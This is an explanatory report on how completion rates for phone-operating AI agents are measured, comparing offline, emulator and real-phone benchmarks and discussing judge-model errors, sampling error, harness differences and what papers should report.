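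The judge's errors make the gaps between models look smaller than they are. In 879 runs that people also reviewed, GRADE's verdicts matched theirs 87.4% of the time. Of the 274 runs it passed, 86 had failed, and it failed 25 runs that had succeeded. If its error rates were the same for every model, Step-GUI-8B's true completion rate would be about 21% instead of 29.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash's would be about 65% instead of 62.0%.

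Human judges also had difficulty with 100 visually ambiguous runs. Five non-experts each agreed with the expert verdict 49% to 60% of the time. With the written guidelines, they agreed 56% to 67% of the time, still below GRADE's 73%.

### Why agents failed on AndroidDaily

Sui and colleagues reviewed the failed runs of the three best general-purpose models and the three best specialized ones. The general-purpose models failed mainly because they responded slowly. Long tasks ran out of time, and some screens changed before the model responded. In one run, the model chose the correct cinema from a list, but the app inserted an AI-generated answer above the list before the tap. The list moved down, and the agent opened the wrong page.

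Slow responses may not fully explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 3 Flash. Pro averaged 30 seconds per step, so 60 steps would take half an hour, which is within the time limit. Only runs with slower-than-average steps or long waits for the phone would have timed out.

The specialized models responded faster but made more poor decisions. Some lost track of their earlier actions and moved back and forth between the same pages until they ran out of steps. Others misread screens they could interpret correctly outside the agent harness. For example, one model tapped a dish of scrambled eggs with tomatoes when the user wanted pizza. When asked an ordinary question about the same image, it correctly answered that the screen showed no pizza. Sui and colleagues suspect that the long history and the required answer format interfere with the model's ability to interpret images.

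### Conflicting results on real phones

Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real has 409 tasks in 104 Chinese apps, and its researchers labeled nearly half of them hard. Five judge models vote on whether each run passed, failed or ended because of an environment problem. The majority verdict matched the experts' label in 92.8% of the 666 runs checked.

Scores are much higher than on the 2026 AndroidDaily. Many models even did better on these real phones than on the 117 screen-only tasks of MobileWorld, the emulator test:

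| Model | MobileWorld, emulator | MobileWorld-Real, phones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 43.9% | 32.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 17.1% | 33.0% |

This doesn't mean that real phones are easier to operate. MobileWorld's tasks are deliberately long, while MobileWorld-Real leaves out tasks that depend on conditions researchers can't reliably restore, such as a particular past order, and excludes environment problems from its scores.

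The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* also gives a score of 97.5% on AndroidDaily and cites Sui and colleagues' paper, but *Trace2World* lists this result under the older set of 235 tasks. Other models' scores fit that explanation. For example, UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B has 61.7% in Alibaba's results, while the smaller UI-Venus-1.5-8B completed only 22.9% of Sui and colleagues' tasks. So the 97.5% is probably not an improvement on Sui and colleagues' best score of 62.0%.

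Agents scored much lower in a third real-phone test than on AndroidWorld. The agent introduced in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but 42.0% of the tasks in its developers' own real-phone test. UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B completed 77.6% on AndroidWorld and 9.7% on the phones. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro had the lowest AndroidWorld score of the three, 71.5%, but the highest real-phone score, 44.7%.

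Two models have scores on both this test and the 2026 AndroidDaily, and each model's two scores are similar even though the tasks differ. Seed 2.0 Pro completed 44.7% of tasks on this test and 45.4% on AndroidDaily, while MAI-UI-8B completed 12.3% and 9.7%. Yet MAI-UI-8B's published AndroidWorld score is 70.7%, close to Seed 2.0 Pro's. Specialized models may learn skills in emulators that transfer poorly to commercial apps, so AndroidWorld can make a small specialized model look as capable as a much stronger general-purpose one.

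### Imitation apps

HyMobileAgent's developers built PhoneWorld, a collection of 34 imitations of commercial apps assembled from 18 reusable components. It has more than 34,000 tasks within single apps and 500 that span several. The developers can reset an app after each run, and a program can check the app's data to see whether the agent succeeded. Agents don't need real accounts and can't spend real money.

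PhoneWorld is also a training environment. HyMobileAgent was trained there, in other emulated environments and on real phones, so its scores don't show how much the imitation apps helped. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built a test on 26 purpose-made apps, and *Trace2World* reconstructs apps from records of real use.

An imitation shopping app can have realistic menus and a checkout page, which AndroidWorld's apps lack. But it doesn't block automated use, and its layout stays the same unless the researchers change it. Agents can practice common tasks in imitation apps, but researchers need real phones to measure how often logins, updates and blocked actions stop an agent.

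### Offline, emulator and real-phone scores

Few models have published scores of all three kinds. In the table, asterisks mark figures in the same row that share a harness, and a dash means no comparable figure was found. The offline scores come from AndroidControl with high-level instructions, except those for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, UI-TARS-1.5 and Step-GUI-8B, which come from recordings in Chinese apps.

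| Model | Offline step accuracy | AndroidWorld | Real phones | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0%* | 42.6%* | 30.3% | *GUI-Libra*, *MobileBench-OL* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.5%* | 7.8%* | 31.6% | *GUI-Libra*, *MobileBench-OL* |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 33.0% | 46.8% | *UI-S1*, *MobileBench-OL* |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 32.8% | 38.9% | *UItron*, *Android Coach* |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.8%* | 54.5%* | 85.4% | *Latent World Action Model*, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
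| UI-TARS-1.5 | 67.7% | – | 42.3% | *Step-GUI Technical Report*, Sui and colleagues |
| Step-GUI-8B | 89.9% | – | 29.1% | *Step-GUI Technical Report*, Sui and colleagues |
| HyMobileAgent | – | 82.6% | 42.0% | *HyMobileAgent* |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | – | 77.6% | 9.7% | *HyMobileAgent* |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | – | 71.5% | 44.7% | *HyMobileAgent* |
| MAI-UI-8B | – | 70.7% | 12.3% | *AndroidFlux*, *HyMobileAgent* |
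| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 65.5% | 86.2% | *AndroidFlux*, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |

GPT-4o used a separate grounding model for its first two scores. GPT-5.6's real-phone score is for the Sol version, which may not be the version used in the other two tests.

Only the first five models have all three scores, and none has all three from the same harness. GPT-5.6 ranks third of the five offline but first in both live tests. Four of the five did better on real phones than on AndroidWorld, but the four models with real-phone scores from *HyMobileAgent* did much worse on real phones. The difference probably comes from the tasks. UItron's and MobileBench-OL's basic tasks average between five and six steps.

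A model's completion rate on real phones also varies from one test to another, so there is no single rate to compare with its offline score. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 38.9% of UItron's tasks but 61.0% of MobileBench-OL's basic set. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 85.4% of MobileWorld-Real but 63.9% of GraceBench, which allowed only 15 actions per run.

### Phone agents for consumers

Google, ByteDance and Zhipu have offered consumers agents that can operate phone apps, but there appear to be no published completion rates for these products. The closest available figures are for the companies' models:

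| Company and model | Company's own figure | Outside tests on real phones |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | – | 62.0% on the 2026 AndroidDaily |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 86.2% on MobileWorld-Real |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | – | 45.4% on the 2026 AndroidDaily, 44.7% in HyMobileAgent's test |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.1 Pro | – | 88.7% on MobileWorld-Real |
| Zhipu, AutoGLM with 9 billion parameters | 80.2% on AndroidWorld | 20.7% in HyMobileAgent's test |
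| Alibaba, Qwen-UI-Agent-27B | 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real | – |

The researchers who ran the outside tests were also developing competing agents, so the tests are not fully independent. The two AutoGLM figures may come from different versions of the model. A consumer product could do better or worse than the model behind it, depending on its harness, the apps it supports and how often it asks the user for help.

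Coati, the agent that Ying and colleagues tested on AndroidWorld, is an app that people can install on their own phones. It completed all 27 runs in a test on a phone with Android 16. Because the test was so small and Coati's developers chose the tasks, the result doesn't show how often the agent would succeed in everyday use.

A completion rate for a consumer agent would also have to account for tasks that the user helps finish. An agent that books a hotel room but leaves the payment to the user may have done what the user wanted, although a strict test would count the booking as incomplete.

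## How reliable live completion rates are

A live completion rate depends on which tasks researchers chose, how they set up the harness, how they decided whether each run succeeded, and chance, so published figures such as 42.6% are less precise than they look.

### Sampling error

The tasks in a test are a small sample of what people might ask a phone to do. If an agent completes a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends about this far on either side of *p*:

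1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

If an agent completes half of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its completion rate runs from about 41% to 59%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many tasks.

| Number of tasks | Margin at 50% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 116 (AndroidWorld) | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 169 (GraceBench) | 7.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 350 (2026 AndroidDaily) | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
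| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero. Rawles and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which avoid this problem. For an agent that completes all 116 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from about 97% to 100%.

If two agents each complete around half of 116 tasks and their results are independent, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Agents usually attempt the same tasks, though, which allows a more sensitive comparison with McNemar's test. It counts only the tasks that one agent completed and the other failed. If there are 20 of these, a split of 15 to 5, which is a lead of 8.6 points, is significant at the 5% level, but 14 to 6 is not. The test requires results for each task, which papers often leave out.

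A confidence interval is also little help in predicting how an agent will do on tasks of a different kind. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 agents on 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps. One was DigiRL, which Bai and colleagues had trained on live runs. It had completed 71.9% of the General tasks in their own live test, but only 1.0% of SPA-Bench's 300 single-app tasks.

### Repeated runs

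An agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time, partly because language models usually choose their outputs with some randomness. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a study of desktop agents, describes other causes, such as a window loading later than before or an unrelated dialog appearing. The agent then sees a slightly different screen and may choose a different action, which changes every screen after it. In three runs of 361 desktop tasks, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, switched between a score of zero and a positive score.

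Overall completion rates vary less between runs than results on individual tasks do, because new successes and new failures partly cancel out. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran four models twice on 278 web tasks, each with two ways of operating the page. For each model and way of operating the page, the overall rates from the two runs never differed by more than 1.4%.

Suppose an agent completes half of AndroidWorld's tasks overall, with an even chance of success on a fifth of the tasks and the same result every time on the rest. About 15% of tasks would then switch between success and failure at least once in three runs, which is within the range for the desktop agents. The overall rate in a single run would usually be within 4 points of its average. The 9-point margin for a single run already includes this variation, so repeating the same tasks many times would only reduce the margin to about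 8 points, and narrowing it much further would take new tasks.

Results seem to vary more between runs when tasks are longer. *ARIA* (2026) ran an agent five times on each of six car touchscreen scenarios. Scenarios of one to three steps gave the same result every time, while those of more than seven steps gave less consistent results. Most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error, such as reaching the step limit.

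On AndroidWorld, the names, dates and amounts in a task can also affect the result. A number called a seed determines these values. Rawles and colleagues ran the agent M3A repeatedly and found that its results varied more across different seeds than with the same seed. With one fixed seed, M3A appeared unable to do some tasks that it could complete with other values. On a different phone model with an older version of Android, M3A completed 28.4% of tasks, a change about as large as those between seeds.

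Larger changes to an app can also affect completion rates. *OpenApps* (2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, and found that average success rates differed between versions of the same apps.

The way a paper combines repeated runs can change its headline figure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task. Two agents with the same 50% completion rate can have very different scores:

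| Agent | One run | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same half of tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Someone who wants an agent to pay a bill every month needs the first kind of reliability. A score based on the best of three attempts would make the second agent look better.

### One model in several harnesses

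Differences between harnesses can be much larger than differences between runs. The table shows published AndroidWorld completion rates for four models:

| Model | Yang and colleagues, model alone | Yang and colleagues, with step summaries | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 15.7% | 14.9% and 22.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 16.5% | Not reported | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.0% | 36.5% | 45.3% |
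| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4% | 39.1% | 47.6% |

In the last column, the two Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores come from Lu and colleagues, who introduced UI-S1. The others come from *UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to train agents with a memory of earlier runs.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 13.5-point gap for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, since the margin of error would be about 11 points even if the two sets of results were independent. One possible cause is the step limit. In the GUI-Libra tests, Yang and colleagues allowed 20 steps for every task. AndroidWorld usually allows twice as many steps as a person needed, so a task that took a person 15 steps would normally have a limit of 30.

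The choice of baseline can change how much a training method appears to help. UI-S1-7B, which Lu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed 34.0% of tasks. Their abstract reports a gain of 12 points over a baseline of 22.0%, while their results table reports a gain of 19 points over the 14.9% that the original model scored with their prompt. The lower baseline is fairer if the trained model used that prompt too. The baseline also affects whether their supervised training looks useful, since that version's score of 21.7% is 6.8 points above the lower baseline but slightly below the higher one.

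Comparing scores from different papers can be even more misleading. Yang and colleagues trained GUI-Libra-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B, and it completed 42.6% of tasks, 12 points more than Qwen3-VL-8B in the same tests. But *UI-Mem* reports a score of 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a reader who compared GUI-Libra-8B with that score would conclude that the training had made the model worse.

Yang and colleagues note that research groups often don't release their evaluation code. They also found that the developers of ScaleCUA, another family of models, had used step summaries to obtain scores that they presented as the performance of the model alone.

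### Deciding whether a run succeeded

A state check always returns the same result for the same data on the phone, but its code may not allow for every valid outcome. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld's checks can reject a valid alternative route or fail because of the particular values in a task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that no automated process confirms in advance that all the randomly generated tasks are possible. The overall effect may be small. Im and colleagues found that, on M3A's runs, AndroidWorld's checks gave a completion rate only 1.7 points lower than human judges did.

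State checks can also miss harm that their designers didn't anticipate. A program that checks only for a correctly worded text message would pass an agent that sent the message and then deleted another conversation.

Researchers have to use other methods in commercial apps. *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 201 tasks in 20 widely used apps. Each task had its own program to check for particular screen elements or actions, and judge models also assessed the runs. The programs could wrongly fail a completed task if a pop-up covered the element being checked.

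The judge models gave all six agents higher completion rates than the programs did. UI-TARS-7B, for example, completed 21.9% of tasks according to the judges and 16.9% according to the programs. Yet both methods matched human verdicts 93.0% of the time for this agent. If people reviewed all 201 runs, the judges must have wrongly passed about five more runs than the programs did and wrongly failed about five fewer.

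Published agreement with human verdicts varies widely:

| Test | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | One judge model | 80% to 86% |
| A3 | Several judge models voting | About 93% |
| A3 | Programs that check the screen or actions | 93% to 96% |
| ProBench | Judge model, final screen | 96.0% |
| ProBench | Judge model, final screen and app's description of each tap | 89.7% |
| ProBench | Judge model, final screen and model's summary of each tap | 94.1% |
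| UI-Mem | Judge model, screenshots | 72.4% |
| UI-Mem | Judge model, text descriptions of the screens | 90.0% |

The results for single judges in A3 come from only 50 tasks, so the difference between 80% and 86% is three verdicts. High agreement can also mean very little when an agent almost always fails. GPT-4o completed about 4% of A3's tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about as often as the actual judges did (95.5%).

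It is more useful to know how often a judge makes each kind of error. Let *g* be the share of failed runs that it passes and *f* the share of successful runs that it fails. If an agent's true completion rate is *p*, the judge reports:

p · (1 − f) + (1 − p) · g

If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones, an agent that completes 20% of tasks scores 26%, and one that completes 60% scores 58%. The judge is 90% accurate for both agents, but its errors raise the weaker agent's score and lower the stronger one's.

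Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues used two judge models to assess the same agents on live websites. GPT-5 led GPT-4.1 by 26.0% to 22.7% when o4-mini was the judge, but trailed it by 33.3% to 36.7% when WebJudge-7B was. Both agents used the same separate grounding model.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the agent it assesses. In ProBench, Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge all the agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which ranked first. If the model misread a screen while acting, it might make the same mistake while judging.

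Researchers usually measure these errors against human judgments, which are sometimes wrong too. In the 2026 AndroidDaily study, non-experts often disagreed with expert verdicts on ambiguous runs.

### Milestones and stopping rules

Some tests check intermediate goals as well as the final result. In A3, Chai and colleagues call these goals essential states. If the task is to open Gmail and select the Drafts folder, the essential states are "Gmail is opened" and "Draft folder is selected". The judge model looks at a few screens at a time and records which states the agent has reached. UI-TARS-7B completed none of A3's hardest tasks but reached 41.8% of their essential states, so it made progress that the completion rate didn't measure.

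This method could pass an agent that undoes its own work. Suppose the task is to search for flights for two adults. The agent selects two adults, accidentally changes the number back to one, and then runs the search. It reached every essential state at some point, but the results are for one passenger.

In SPA-Bench, the method depends on how many apps a task involves. For a task in one app, a program first looks for required words on the screen, and GPT-4o then judges the runs that pass. For tasks across several apps, a model divides the run by app and another judges each part in order. Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts with human ones using the F1 score, which combines false passes and false failures and equals 1 if there are none:

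| Tasks | F1 score | Errors for every 100 successes correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| English, one app | 0.926 | 16 |
| Chinese, one app | 0.884 | 26 |
| Several apps | 0.845 | 37 |

Tests also differ on whether an agent has to stop by itself. SPA-Bench gives credit for a completed task even if the agent keeps going until it runs out of steps, while ProBench requires the agent to declare that it has finished. In Chen and colleagues' data, SeeAct completed 39.3% of English single-app tasks and MobileAgent 38.7%. If only runs in which the agent stopped by itself counted, SeeAct would fall to an estimated 18% and MobileAgent to an estimated 33%.

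### Why live tests are hard to repeat

App updates can break both agents and the tests used to measure them. Chai and colleagues wrote their tasks and checking programs for specific app versions and warn that other versions may give different results.

Earlier runs can also affect later ones. If one agent subscribes to a YouTube channel, the next will find the task already done. SPA-Bench restores each emulator from a saved copy, but that doesn't change data on a company's servers, so Chen and colleagues had to undo subscriptions by hand. They also used different names in related tasks, for instance when an agent had to create several folders. For ProBench, researchers cleared the history in every app before each run.

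Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. SPA-Bench automatically repeats a run after a network failure, an Android fault or a CAPTCHA. Zhang and colleagues had to repeat 88 of GraceBench's 3,718 runs (2.4%) because 78 had ended in an error and 10 hadn't started properly.

### Time and money

Chen and colleagues published the time and model fees per step for agents using GPT-4o in 2024. Scaled up to 1,000 steps on one emulator, roughly enough for 100 tasks of 10 steps, the figures are:

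| Agent | Time | Model fees | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 2.7 hours | $116 | 48.7% |
| M3A | 5.4 hours | $92 | 64.0% |
| AutoDroid | 9.4 hours | $8 | 32.7% |
| MobileAgentV2 | 15.6 hours | $67 | 43.3% |

A computer with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory could run up to eight emulators at once, which would reduce M3A's running time to less than an hour. An offline test of the same agent would have similar fees per step, because it would still send the screens to the model. It would save mainly on waiting, setting up phones and checking results.

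Cost limits the size of some live tests. For this reason, *AndroidLens* (2025) used only 110 randomly selected tasks in its live evaluation. It also left out some models because its tasks required swiping from an exact starting point, which those models couldn't do.

Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points at a 50% completion rate takes about 1,070 tasks. At M3A's speed and 2024 prices, running them all once, at 10 steps per task, would take about 7 hours on eight emulators and cost about $980. Writing the tasks and the programs that check them would probably take far more work than running them.

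### Whether repeatability favors offline tests

Lu and colleagues describe offline evaluation as fast but unrealistic, and live evaluation as accurate but expensive. Offline scores are more precise than live ones. With 7,708 steps from AndroidControl, a step accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, or somewhat more because steps from the same task are related. Another team can also repeat an offline test years later on the same screens.

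Offline tests are precise enough to detect small improvements that one live run could miss. If better tapping raised an agent's completion rate on AndroidWorld from 50% to 53%, the agent would complete three or four more tasks, too few to rule out luck in a single run. An offline test with thousands of taps could show that the agent had become better at locating buttons.

Offline next-action prediction could not show that an agent completed more tasks. In Im and colleagues' comparison, M3A's offline score with one accepted action per step was half its live completion rate. Recording more tasks of the same kind would make the offline score more precise but would not bring it closer to the live rate. Running more live tasks would reduce the sampling error in the live rate.

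A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the error differs between agents. GPT-5 mini scored lower than GUI-Libra-3B offline but completed more live tasks. Its live lead of 15.7 points is larger than the margin of sampling error, which is about 12 points.

Live tests have errors that adding more tasks won't remove, such as a judge that passes too many failed runs. Researchers can measure these errors by reviewing a sample of runs, as they did for several of the tests above. Offline results can also differ between research groups, because prompts and matching rules affect them. There is therefore a strong case for using offline tests to measure separate skills, such as locating a button, but not for using them in place of a completion rate.

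### What to report with a completion rate

A reader needs the following details to interpret a completion rate:

- **Tasks and runs:** the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, a confidence interval, and whether the score is an average or the best of several attempts.
- **Harness:** the exact model version, prompts, action format, memory and any additional models, along with the original model's score in the same harness if the paper claims an improvement.
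- **Limits:** the maximum number of steps, any time limit, and whether the agent had to stop by itself.
- **Verdicts:** who or what decided whether each run succeeded, with separate rates of false passes and false failures for judge models.
- **Conditions:** the phone or emulator, the Android and app versions, the dates of the runs, and how the researchers prepared accounts and removed leftover data.
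- **Missing runs:** how many runs they repeated or excluded, and why.

Results for each task would let others compare two agents with McNemar's test, and recordings of the runs would let them check the verdicts even after the apps have changed. Zhang and colleagues kept the actions, screenshots and video from most of GraceBench's runs for this purpose.
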